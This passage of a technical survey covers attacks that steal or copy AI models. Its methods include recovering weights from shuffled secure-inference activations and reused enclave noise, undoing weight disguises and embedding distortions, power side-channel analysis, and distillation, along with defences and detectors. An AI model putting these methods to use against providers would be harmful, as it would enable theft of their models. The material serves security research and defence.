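Secure inference lets a customer use a model without revealing the prompt to the server or learning the server's weights. In a common design, a cryptographic protocol splits each number into two random-looking shares, one for each side, that add up to the true value. Matrix multiplications are fairly fast, but nonlinear functions need dozens of rounds of communication and cause 75 to 90% of the delay.

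Some systems therefore reveal the activations to the customer, whose computer applies the nonlinear functions to ordinary numbers. This makes inference tens of times faster, but it gives the customer the input and output of every matrix. As a defence, these systems put the entries of each vector in a new random order before revealing them. GELU treats every entry separately, so it works in any order, and the protocol restores the original order afterwards. A vector with only 100 entries has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, which seemed to rule out guessing the right one.

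In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can work out how the shuffled order differs between runs. The attacker sends the same prompt many times. Apart from their order, the activations at each layer are almost the same every time, with tiny random differences from the protocol's rounding. If one run gives (0.31, −1.20, 2.05) and the next gives (2.0501, 0.3102, −1.1999), the matching entries are easy to see. For longer vectors, a standard algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total squared difference. The attacker can then put all the runs in the same order as the first.

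Attackers recover the matrices with their rows and columns rearranged, and they never learn the true order. This rearrangement is one of the symmetries described earlier, so the copy works as long as the order of each layer's outputs matches the order of the next layer's inputs.

This alignment works only if the runs are similar, but similar inputs make the equations ill-conditioned. Li and colleagues therefore collected 16 times the minimum number of runs and ignored directions in which the inputs barely varied. Lowering the protocol's precision from 18 bits to 14 made the runs differ more, which caused more mismatched entries but sometimes gave more accurate weights.

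In tests on Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the attack matched at least 97% of the entries in the layers checked. The reported difference between the recovered and original weights was mostly between 0.0001 and 0.01, but reached about 0.08 in one GPT-2 layer. These errors were large enough to worsen the copies' predictions, raising their perplexity.

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
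| Copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

At most six minutes of fine-tuning repaired nearly all the damage. The last row may slightly overstate how well the copies compare with the originals, because the originals had no extra fine-tuning.

The attack took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2, at an estimated cost of about $1. That estimate assumes one-word answers and ordinary API prices, but a service that runs a cryptographic protocol would probably charge more. Li and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2, and they expect the recovered weights to be less accurate for larger models.

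Some systems also keep the multiplications inside attention private, so the customer sees the attention scores but not the queries and keys. The equations are still linear, but the unknown for each head is now the combined query-key matrix, which has 768² = 589,824 entries in GPT-2. The researchers recovered the combined value-output matrices but left the query-key matrix to future work.

They recommend computing LayerNorm privately. This adds little delay because LayerNorm needs only one slow operation per vector. It would hide the input or output of every matrix multiplication, so the attacker would no longer have the input-output pairs needed to solve for W. The attacker could still see the input and output of a longer stretch of the model, but that stretch would be nonlinear. Adding noise to the activations helps less, because enough noise to prevent alignment could also make the model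 less accurate.

### Enclaves that reuse their noise

A company that installs its model on a customer's machine can protect it with an enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's owner can't inspect. Enclaves on phones and laptops are often too small to hold a large model. They may have 128 MB of memory or less, while one matrix from LLaMA-3 8B takes 224 MB in the number format these systems use. Many designs therefore keep the secret keys and light calculations in the enclave and send the large multiplications to the graphics processor (GPU), where the owner can observe them.

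*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies a design based on the TransLinkGuard system. The GPU holds the weight matrices with their rows or columns in a secret order. These matrices give correct results only if the activations arrive in the matching order, so the enclave rearranges the activations first. To hide the rearrangement from the owner, it also adds a random noise vector m. After the GPU multiplies the noisy activations by a weight matrix W, the enclave subtracts the noise's contribution, mW.

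Calculating mW for fresh noise m takes as much work as the multiplication that the enclave is meant to avoid. A faster method is to prepare K noise vectors and their products with W in advance, then mix them in random proportions for each query. With K = 10, this reduces the memory for each layer of LLaMA-3 8B from 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the time from 70 to 0.23 milliseconds. But every mixture lies in the same K-dimensional subspace, whatever the proportions.

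A case with K = 1 and three entries shows why this is a problem. Suppose the noise, after rearrangement, is always a multiple of (1, 2, 3). An attacker who submits a vector of zeros gets back pure noise, such as (2, 4, 6), and learns its direction. They then submit (1, 0, 0) and get back (5, 10, 16). Without the submitted 1, this would be (5, 10, 15), so the enclave must have moved the first entry to the third position.

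Doing this for every entry reveals the whole secret order. The attacker can then unscramble the matrices already stored on the GPU instead of solving for the weights. In Saini and colleagues' tests, the attack failed with fewer than K noise samples and always succeeded once it had enough to determine the whole subspace. The table shows how long it took to recover one layer's secret order.

| Model | Entries in the secret order | Minutes |
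|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 |

At this rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The attacker ends up with the exact weights. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original, and generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

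These timings come from a simulation of the protocol, not an attack on a commercial product. The attacker must also be able to submit chosen vectors to the enclave. The paper's case against TransLinkGuard assumes that a practical version would have to reuse its noise. Some related systems, including Soter, explicitly reuse secret vectors. Soter hides test calculations among the real ones to check that the GPU's owner hasn't tampered with the results, but the reuse lets the owner recognize the tests and answer only those honestly.

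Mixing a random subset of the K vectors for each query doesn't prevent the leak, because the noise stays in the same subspace. Increasing K only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and an enclave with 128 MB of memory limits K to about 56 for LLaMA-3 8B. Generating fresh noise for every query prevents the leak, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. For a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first output token rose from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds.

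### Disguised weights with a shared mask

ArrowCloak, a scheme published in 2025, masks the weights instead of the activations. It multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a secret number, adds a secret multiple of one shared vector and shuffles the columns. The shared vector is meant to stop an earlier attack. Without it, scaling and shuffling would leave each column pointing in its original direction. In a model fine-tuned from a public one, most columns would then point in nearly the same direction as the public model's, so an attacker could match them.

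The mask has the same weakness as the reused noise, since it changes every column along a single direction. An attacker who knows that direction can ignore the part of each column that lies along it and match the rest. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimated the mask's direction from the disguised weights and removed it. They recovered 99.92 to 100% of the column order in six tests, without querying the model. The classifiers they rebuilt gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5% of inputs. The attack requires the public model that the owner started from.

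Liu and colleagues also tested masks with more directions, which require more computation in the enclave. On a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, raising the number of directions from 64 to 512 reduced the copy's agreement with the original from 96% to 48%, no better than guessing. The attack still recovered 99.98% of the column order. A mask with many directions can therefore prevent an attacker from copying the model's behaviour even when it doesn't hide the column order.

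Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked a broader family of disguises, which combine shuffling, scaling, low-rank masks and changes to a few scattered weights. Many of these systems change their secret keys regularly, which can help the attacker because each new key disguises the same underlying weights differently. The attacker can compare these versions to remove most of the disguise, then fine-tune the result on answers from the protected model, typically using less than 1% as much data as the original training set.

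This attack aims to copy the model's behavior rather than recover its exact weights. Zhou and colleagues propose stronger disguises that also mix the rows and columns with one another. On average, these reduced the copies' accuracy to that of a copy made without access to the weights. They tested the new disguises only against their existing attack, so an attack designed to defeat these disguises might do better.

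Another option is to run the whole model in protected hardware. Recent NVIDIA server GPUs support this, but most of the phones and computers these schemes are meant for don't.

### Embedding services

An embedding service deliberately exposes a representation, because customers pay for the vectors. To copy the encoder, an attacker sends it many texts, records the vectors and trains a new encoder to produce the same ones. Each vector gives the new encoder much more to learn from than a single label would, because it contains many numbers (1,536 per passage for one of OpenAI's embedding models). *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) says that some interfaces may also reveal the encoder's architecture family, which would help an attacker choose a model to start from.

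*Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) shows that commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Cohere can be copied for less than $300, with copies that find relevant documents as effectively as the originals. The same approach can train one copy on several commercial models at once, or produce a copy that returns shorter vectors and still searches competitively.

A copy with vectors of the same length as the original's can reproduce the representation the service sells, but its earlier layers may work differently. A copy with shorter vectors usually can't reproduce the full representation, so it copies mainly the behaviour that matters for search. Neither kind of copy contains the original weights, but either may still compete with the original service. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a copy can outperform the original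 if the attacker combines several models or adapts the copy to a particular domain.

A provider can make its vectors less useful for training a copy by distorting them. It might keep only the largest entries, which turns (0.82, −0.13, 0.41) into (0.82, 0, 0.41), round each entry, which gives (0.8, −0.1, 0.4), or add noise. In one earlier study of image encoders, such distortions reduced a copy's accuracy from 78% to 42%.

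Attackers can undo much of this damage. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained 128 image encoders and distorted the encoders' vectors in the same ways. They used the results to train classifiers that recognize which distortion a provider has applied, and networks that estimate the original vector. The table compares how accurately copies classified small photographs when an existing attack trained them on distorted vectors and on repaired ones.

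| Defence | Trained on distorted vectors | Trained on repaired vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest entries | 65% | 79% |
| Round each entry | 66% | 76% |
| Add noise | 66% | 75% |

The largest improvement was from 71% to 96%, on handwritten digits protected by both rounding and noise. Repair also worked when the networks had never seen the provider's distortion, raising accuracy on the photographs by about 8 to 10 points. These were image encoders, so the figures may differ for text. Repair should still be possible there, because a provider can't remove too much information without making the vectors useless to its customers.

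Providers could also look for suspicious queries. An attacker who wants to copy the whole encoder has to send a wide range of inputs, while most customers use it for a narrower task. But some legitimate customers also have varied data, and Ren and colleagues point out that abnormal queries are hard to define.

Watermarks help the owner prove copying afterwards, but don't prevent it. EmbMarker, the first watermark for embedding services, chooses a set of moderately common words and moves the vector for any text that contains them slightly towards a secret vector. A copy trained on these vectors reproduces this shift. The owner can test a suspected copy by checking whether texts with the chosen words produce vectors unusually close to the secret one.

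*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers and defenders responded to each other. One attack removed EmbMarker's signal by finding and removing the component that the marked vectors shared. In response, WARDEN used several secret vectors, and EspeW marked only a few entries of each vector. WET instead applies a secret linear transformation to every vector. The paper's own method, SemMark, marks texts in certain regions of meaning, so the owner can check a suspected copy using ordinary sentences without special words. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another localized watermark.

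A thief could also rotate all of the copy's vectors. This leaves the distances between texts unchanged, so the copy would still work for search. A watermark test that compares the copy's vectors directly with the owner's would first have to undo the rotation.

No design change can fully prevent this leak while the service still returns accurate vectors. A provider could reveal less by running the search itself and returning only the matching documents, but it would no longer be selling embeddings.

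### Weights from power measurements

An attacker with physical access to a device can also measure its power consumption, which depends on the numbers it processes. Alhalawani and colleagues used known weights to interpret this kind of signal in their electromagnetic attack. Recovering unknown weights is much harder, because each measurement indicates an activation only roughly.

The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption keys. A processor calculates a dot product by multiplying one weight by one input at each step and adding the result to a running total. Its power consumption depends partly on how many bits of the total change. The attacker tries every plausible value for the first weight, predicts the bit changes for thousands of inputs and keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measured power consumption. They then repeat this for each remaining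 weight. They need the weights of one layer before they can calculate the inputs to the next.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack on trained image classifiers. They first assumed measurements without noise. The table shows how many traces, each a recording of the model processing one input, the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original.

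| Model | Layers | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

By comparison, recovering the key of the widely used AES cipher took fewer than ten perfect traces. The number of traces needed for the classifiers grew roughly exponentially with depth, while the number of weights made little difference. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computing. Exact weights were even harder to recover, and 150,000 traces weren't enough to get all of them from the small classifier.

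One reason is that a classifier discards details as it processes an image, so the inputs to its deeper layers vary less. The attacker then has fewer distinct cases for testing each weight, just as a matrix is hard to recover from nearly parallel inputs. Real photographs gave better results than random inputs because they produced more varied activations in the deeper layers.

Rounding also makes different weights look the same. Suppose the running total is 50.0 and the processor keeps three digits. Adding 0.021 or 0.022 leaves the total at 50.0, so the attacker can't tell which of the two weights the model has. But rounding also limits how far errors spread. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the effect on the running total usually disappeared within a few steps. Small errors in the recovered weights therefore don't necessarily build up from layer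 to layer, and an approximate copy can be as accurate as the original.

With realistic noise, the attack failed within the first two layers. Using 12.24 million traces of the trained network EfficientNet-B0, the attacker recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's. An earlier physical experiment had done far better, but it used random weights and gave the attacker the correct earlier values at every step. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated those conditions with the same amount of noise, accuracy rose to 86% in the first layer and 76% in the second.

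None of these simulations used a language model. The researchers doubt that their methods would scale to large language models, which are much deeper than these classifiers. A manufacturer could make the attack harder by adding electrical noise. In the small classifier, even slight noise multiplied the number of traces needed by about 100.

Extracting only some of a model's layers can still help an attacker copy it. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had extracted successfully and retrained the rest. They needed less training data to match the original model's accuracy than when they trained a copy from scratch.

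## Copies trained on outputs, and whether they share the original's internals

An attacker who can't measure a model's activations or power consumption can still train a copy on its outputs. This is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the copy is the student. Distilling someone else's model without permission is a form of model extraction, and the result is at best a functional copy.

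The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

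### Training on text and training on logits

In text distillation, the attacker sends prompts, records the replies and trains the student to predict each token of each reply. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

text loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_S is the student's probability for the token that the teacher produced, and the sum runs over all n tokens.

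In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution p_T at every position:

logit loss = (1/n) × Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The difference shows up in the toy model, whose four tokens have probabilities of 22.5%, 8.3%, 61.0% and 8.3%. If the model outputs token 3, a student that swaps the probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 has a text loss of −log 0.610 = 0.494, the same as a perfect copy. Its logit loss is 0.142, while a perfect copy's is zero. An attacker who sees only text could find the mistake by sending the same prompt many times and counting the replies, but that takes far more queries.

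Attackers often divide both models' logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of token 3 falls from 61% to 43%, so less likely tokens have more influence on the loss. Many methods also add the text loss on known correct answers.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, measured how much a student model gains from a teacher's logits. A Qwen2.5 student with 3 billion parameters solved 68.4% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on the correct answers alone, and 73.1% when it also learned from the logits. For a Llama student of the same size, the logits made no real difference (46.9% and 46.3%). Each student shared a tokenizer with its teacher, because the logit loss compares probabilities token by token. Since several leading models no longer return logprobs,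 attackers copying them have to rely on text.

### How well text-only copying works

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six text-only attacks under the same conditions. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every student started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each attack could use up to 1,000 queries.

The table shows average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and how similar the students' replies were to the teacher's on 3,000 other prompts. Similarity is about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences in a reply that duplicate another sequence in the same reply.

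| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's full replies | 61.1% | 0.337 | 12% |
| SODA | Pairs in which the teacher's reply beats the student's | 61.1% | 0.338 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer, cut out of each reply | 61.1% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | Replies to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 | 12% |
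| LoRD | The teacher's replies and the student's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | A second network that tells teacher from student | 55.8% | 0.148 | 56% |

The simplest attack, SeqKD, did as well as any of the elaborate ones. Model Leeching produced a student that was as accurate as SeqKD's on the tests but wrote quite different replies, presumably because it had never trained on a full reply. Scores also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. GAD's student had the best score on school mathematics, 86.1%, and the worst on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at 35.1%.

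It's hard to tell how much of this ability came from the teacher, because the students were already capable models and the benchmark gives no score for them before the attack. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. More queries should have helped if the student were learning much from the teacher, so it probably had most of this ability from the start. More queries also made the imitation worse, with similarity falling from 0.337 to 0.139 and repetition rising from 12% to 46% between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

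These attacks also trained only a small set of added weights, and the largest used 10,000 queries, whereas Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns against Claude. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded laboratory could achieve.

### Stealing the last layer and distilling the rest

If an API does return enough logits, an attacker can combine distillation with the recovery of the unembedding matrix W. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can’t Steal*, tested this on DistilGPT2, a model with six blocks and about 81 million parameters. They first estimated W from the singular value decomposition of its logits, using fewer than 10,000 queries. They then fixed the recovered matrix in place as part of a student and trained only the student's blocks, on public text from Wikipedia. The loss was

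τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student) + 0.1 × (text loss on the real next token)

where τ is the temperature and the KL divergence compares the softened probabilities. The whole attack took less than 24 hours of GPU time.

| Model | Blocks | Perplexity | KL from teacher | Cosine similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6 | 1,826 | 0 | 1 |
| Student | 4 | 2,013 | 19.26 | 0.973 |
| Student | 6 | 1,959 | 15.66 | 0.977 |
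| Student | 8 | 1,940 | 13.92 | 0.976 |

Gharami and colleagues conclude that the six-block student reproduces 97.6% of the geometry of the teacher's hidden states. There are several reasons to doubt this, including the teacher's poor performance. Its perplexity was 1,826, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues measured a perplexity of 21 for the closely related GPT-2, though not necessarily on the same text. Because the teacher's score was so poor, the student didn't have to match much to come within 7% of it.

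The reported KL divergence of 15.66 is stranger, because a student that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most log 50,257, or 10.8, per token. Either the figure is on some other scale, or the student matches the teacher's probabilities worse than a uniform guess would.

Cosine similarity can be high just because two vectors share one large entry. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, even though their second entries have opposite signs. The paper reports no baseline, such as the similarity between the teacher and an untrained student. It also doesn't explain how the hidden states were compared, given that the recovered W, and therefore the student, may use a different basis from the teacher's.

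The experiment also lacks a comparison student trained without the stolen matrix W, so it doesn't establish that stealing W helped. The attack needs at least d + 1 logits per query (769 for DistilGPT2), but OpenAI's API returns at most 20.

### How distillation rearranges a model

DistilGPT2, the teacher in that experiment, was itself distilled from the twelve-block GPT-2. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how the two models continue a sequence of numbers scattered through otherwise meaningless sentences. They scored each model by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over scrambled prompts and recorded how much the score fell.

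Both models had attention heads that detected the numbers, heads that moved them to the last position, and heads that attended to the latest number to work out the next. But the student depended much more on each head.

| Role of the attention head | Fall in GPT-2's score without it | Fall in DistilGPT2's score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding similar earlier tokens | 28% | No such head |
| Detecting numbers | 33% | 88% |
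| Moving numbers to the last position | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student also combined the functions of two of GPT-2's feed-forward layers into one. Another layer in GPT-2 pushed the answer towards repeating the last number, and the student improved on GPT-2 by dropping this effect.

The pattern held for two other pairs of models. On average, removing a component hurt the student 2.6 to 4 times as much as the teacher. Some of this difference is unavoidable because smaller models have fewer components. Still, an attacker who studied DistilGPT2 to find GPT-2's weak points would overestimate the effect of disabling a single head, because GPT-2 has other heads that can partly take over.

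Haskins and Adams also devised an alignment score. For each component of the teacher they find the most similar one in the student, then multiply that similarity by how closely the two agree in importance:

similarity × (1 − |difference in importance|)

The score is the average over all the teacher's components. On the number task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945, and BERT and its student DistilBERT scored 0.887. The BERT pair performed more similarly on the task than the GPT-2 pair despite its lower score, so similar performance was a poor guide to similar internals. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have different architectures and were never teacher and student, scored 0.765, so a high score is weaker evidence of shared internals than it looks.

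The highest score, 0.978, was for Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a 4-billion-parameter student. But Minitron's developers made it by deleting layers from Llama and training the rest on Llama's logits, so much of its internal structure came directly from Llama. An attacker without access to Llama's weights couldn't do this.

### Matching components as well as answers

A student might learn the teacher's method better if its training also rewarded similar activations. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They started from attention heads that earlier research had linked to a task. To pair up heads across models, they disabled each one in turn and matched each of the student's heads to the teacher's head whose removal had the most similar effect. The training loss was

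loss on the teacher's answers + λ × Σ (1 − CKA)

with one term per pair of heads. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, takes a batch of prompts, calculates how similar the activations for each pair of prompts are in each head, and compares the two sets of similarities. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a head's activations doesn't change it, and the two heads can have different widths.

One task was entity tracking, in which the model reads which object is in which box and has to name what is in one of the boxes. The other was a theory-of-mind test about what characters in a story believe. The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student.

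| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Teacher's answers | 78% | 63% |
| Teacher's logits | 78% | 63% |
| Answers, plus matching whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| Answers, plus matching paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Answers, plus matching randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| The teacher itself | 85% | 76% |

Matching the right attention heads helped the student, but it did worse with the wrong ones matched than with no training. It gained little on theory of mind and stayed well below its teacher.

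The internal measurements are more relevant to extraction. In the 1-billion-parameter student, the average CKA between paired heads on the entity task was 0.37 before training. Training on answers alone raised it to 0.41, while matching heads raised it to 0.71. The larger increase was expected because CKA was part of the loss, but two measures that weren't in the loss moved the same way. Three key heads' attention to the correct object rose from 37% to 44% with answers alone and to 56% with matching. The correlation between head importance rankings in the student and teacher rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with matching.

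So a student can get noticeably better at a task by copying the teacher's answers while its internals become barely more similar to the teacher's. This is consistent with Nielsen and colleagues' proof that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, and here it happened in an ordinary training run.

An attacker who sees only text can't use the better method, because it requires changing the teacher's activations before training to pair up the heads, then reading them during training. It also requires a known set of heads for the task and a student that can already do the task a little. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore recommend it for transferring specific skills, and recommend ordinary distillation for making a generally capable small model.

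### Carrying steering vectors between models

Another test of whether two models share internals is to find a steering vector s in one and use it in the other. The vector must be translated first, because the models may have different widths and bases. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, did this with the models' unembedding matrices. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, so each token has a row u in the first model's matrix and a row u′ in the second's. Using 100,000 tokens, they fitted the matrix A that makes A u as close as possible to u′, then added A s to the second model's hidden states.

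Transferring steering vectors between models worked in most of Lee and colleagues' tests. Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on traits such as sycophancy and short-sightedness much as its own vectors did. Vectors that made one GPT-2 model less toxic usually did the same for GPT-2 models of other sizes. It's surprising that a map fitted only at the output works for vectors added in middle layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that residual connections explain this, since whatever an early layer adds to the hidden state can persist to the end.

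These models were close relatives, with the same developer, the same tokenizer and probably much of the same training data. Even models this closely related don't always have similar internals. In the Gemma 2 family, the tokens' positions relative to one another differed much more between sizes, and the published transfer tests cover only Llama 3 and GPT-2. The evidence for transfer across architectures is weaker. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found that a direction from a model that fills in masked words in several passes did not reliably carry over to an ordinary Llama model, which writes one token after another.

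### Would a stolen unembedding matrix help?

The translation uses unembedding matrices, and attackers have stolen such matrices from commercial models. An attacker could therefore develop a steering vector on a copy and try to translate it for the target using the stolen matrix. None of these experiments tested this. The algebra suggests that the stolen matrix would help little, but that is this subsection's reasoning, not a reported result.

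The attacker knows the stolen matrix W only as Ŵ = W B, where B is an unknown invertible matrix. They can calculate how the steering vector changes the copy's logits, then search for a vector v̂ such that Ŵ v̂ matches that change. But v̂ is in the attacker's own coordinates. The vector to add to the target's final hidden state is B v̂, because W(B v̂) = Ŵ v̂, and the attacker can't compute it without knowing B. Even fitting the ellipsoid would only narrow B down to a rotation or reflection.

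Lee and colleagues' map can also give the steering vector the wrong length or direction here. If the target's rows were all twice as long as the copy's, the map would double the vector, when it should halve it to get the same change in logits. A uniform error like this is harmless because the attacker can adjust the steering strength. But a matrix recovered by singular value decomposition can be stretched by different amounts in different directions, and the error would then change the vector's direction as well as its length.

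Even with B, the attacker would need write access to the target's activations. An attacker with that access hardly needs the stolen matrix, because they could solve for W directly in the target's own basis.

An attacker limited to text could look for a prompt that imitates the steering vector's effect on the copy, then send that prompt to the target. Akar's results suggest that such prompts may not transfer well, since text optimized on one Gemma model rarely worked on a larger one. A stolen W is probably more useful for distillation, because it helps recover the target's final hidden states, which a student model can then train on.

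### Making outputs harder to learn from

A provider can try to return outputs that customers can use but student models can't learn much from. Fang and colleagues start from the idea that two prompts can have the same next token but very different logits, and that students learn from the difference. They measure this with the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y), the information that the logits Z give about the prompt X beyond the correct next token Y. If the provider returned only that token, this quantity would be zero, and logit distillation would be no better than training on the answers.

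Their defence multiplies the logits by a matrix M before releasing them. They train M to keep the correct token likely while turning a simulated student's update away from its original direction. By the end of training, the original and altered updates were about 100 degrees apart.

| Student | Test | Correct answers only | Plus original logits | Plus altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | School mathematics | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
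| Qwen2.5 1.5B | School mathematics | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | School mathematics | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harder mathematics | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |

In three of these cases, the student did worse with the altered logits than with no logits. The exception is the larger Qwen student on school mathematics, which kept more than half of its gain. On the harder test, the defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%.

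Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying by M can't increase I(X; Z | Y), but the theorem doesn't guarantee a decrease. If M is invertible, as nearly all matrices of this form are, the altered logits contain exactly the same information as the originals, and an attacker who worked out M could undo it. None of the four distillation methods tested included a step to do this. The altered logits still come from a hidden state of width d, so M wouldn't hide the model's width.

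Defences for text have had less effect. Liu and colleagues tested three of them against three attacks, using a Qwen2.5 teacher of 72 billion parameters and students of 7 billion. One defence chooses tokens that should mislead a student, one retrains the teacher's last layer to make its text harder to imitate, and one rewrites each answer before releasing it. The largest drop in a student's accuracy was from 63.3% to 59.8%. In the other eight combinations of defence and attack, the change was about one point or less, and the student improved in two of them.

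### Tracing copies and detecting extraction traffic

A provider could instead mark its text, so that a student trained on it inherits a detectable signal. Three such schemes did poorly in the same benchmark. One usually produced no signal. Another, Radioactivity, strongly indicated that a QEDKS student had trained on marked text (p = 0.00000003), but it indicated this just as strongly for a student trained on unmarked text, so a provider relying on it could accuse an innocent developer.

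Comparing answers directly was no more reliable. DuFFin, a test of whether one model descends from another, measures how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the teacher to 508 exam questions. The three copies agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't a copy in this experiment, agreed on 71%.

The remaining option is to catch the attacker while they are still collecting data. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into an embedding vector and compare a batch of recent queries with past traffic from ordinary customers. If k(x, y) measures the similarity of two queries, their statistic is

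(average k within the batch) + (average k within past traffic) − 2 × (average k between the two)

This measure is close to zero when the two sets of queries are alike. The detector raises an alarm when the measure exceeds 95% of the values found by comparing ordinary traffic with itself.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 94% of batches in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59% when 5% were. In one test, attackers who chose less conspicuous queries lowered detection of the 5% batches from 84% to 70%, but their student model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. The detector needs clean records of ordinary traffic for comparison, and when 5% of the traffic in those records came from attackers, it flagged 63% of ordinary batches.

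The detector did much worse against SeqKD, the simplest attack in the October benchmark, which grouped queries into batches of 50. It caught none of SeqKD's batches, but it caught every batch from QEDKS, whose queries a program had expanded from three starting questions. Four-fifths of SeqKD's pool consisted of prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, so its queries looked like ordinary traffic.

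Spreading queries over many accounts makes detection even harder. The accounts Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges each, less than half of a 1,500-query batch. A provider would have to combine traffic from several accounts to fill a batch, and unless it already suspected which accounts belonged together, most of the queries could come from ordinary customers.
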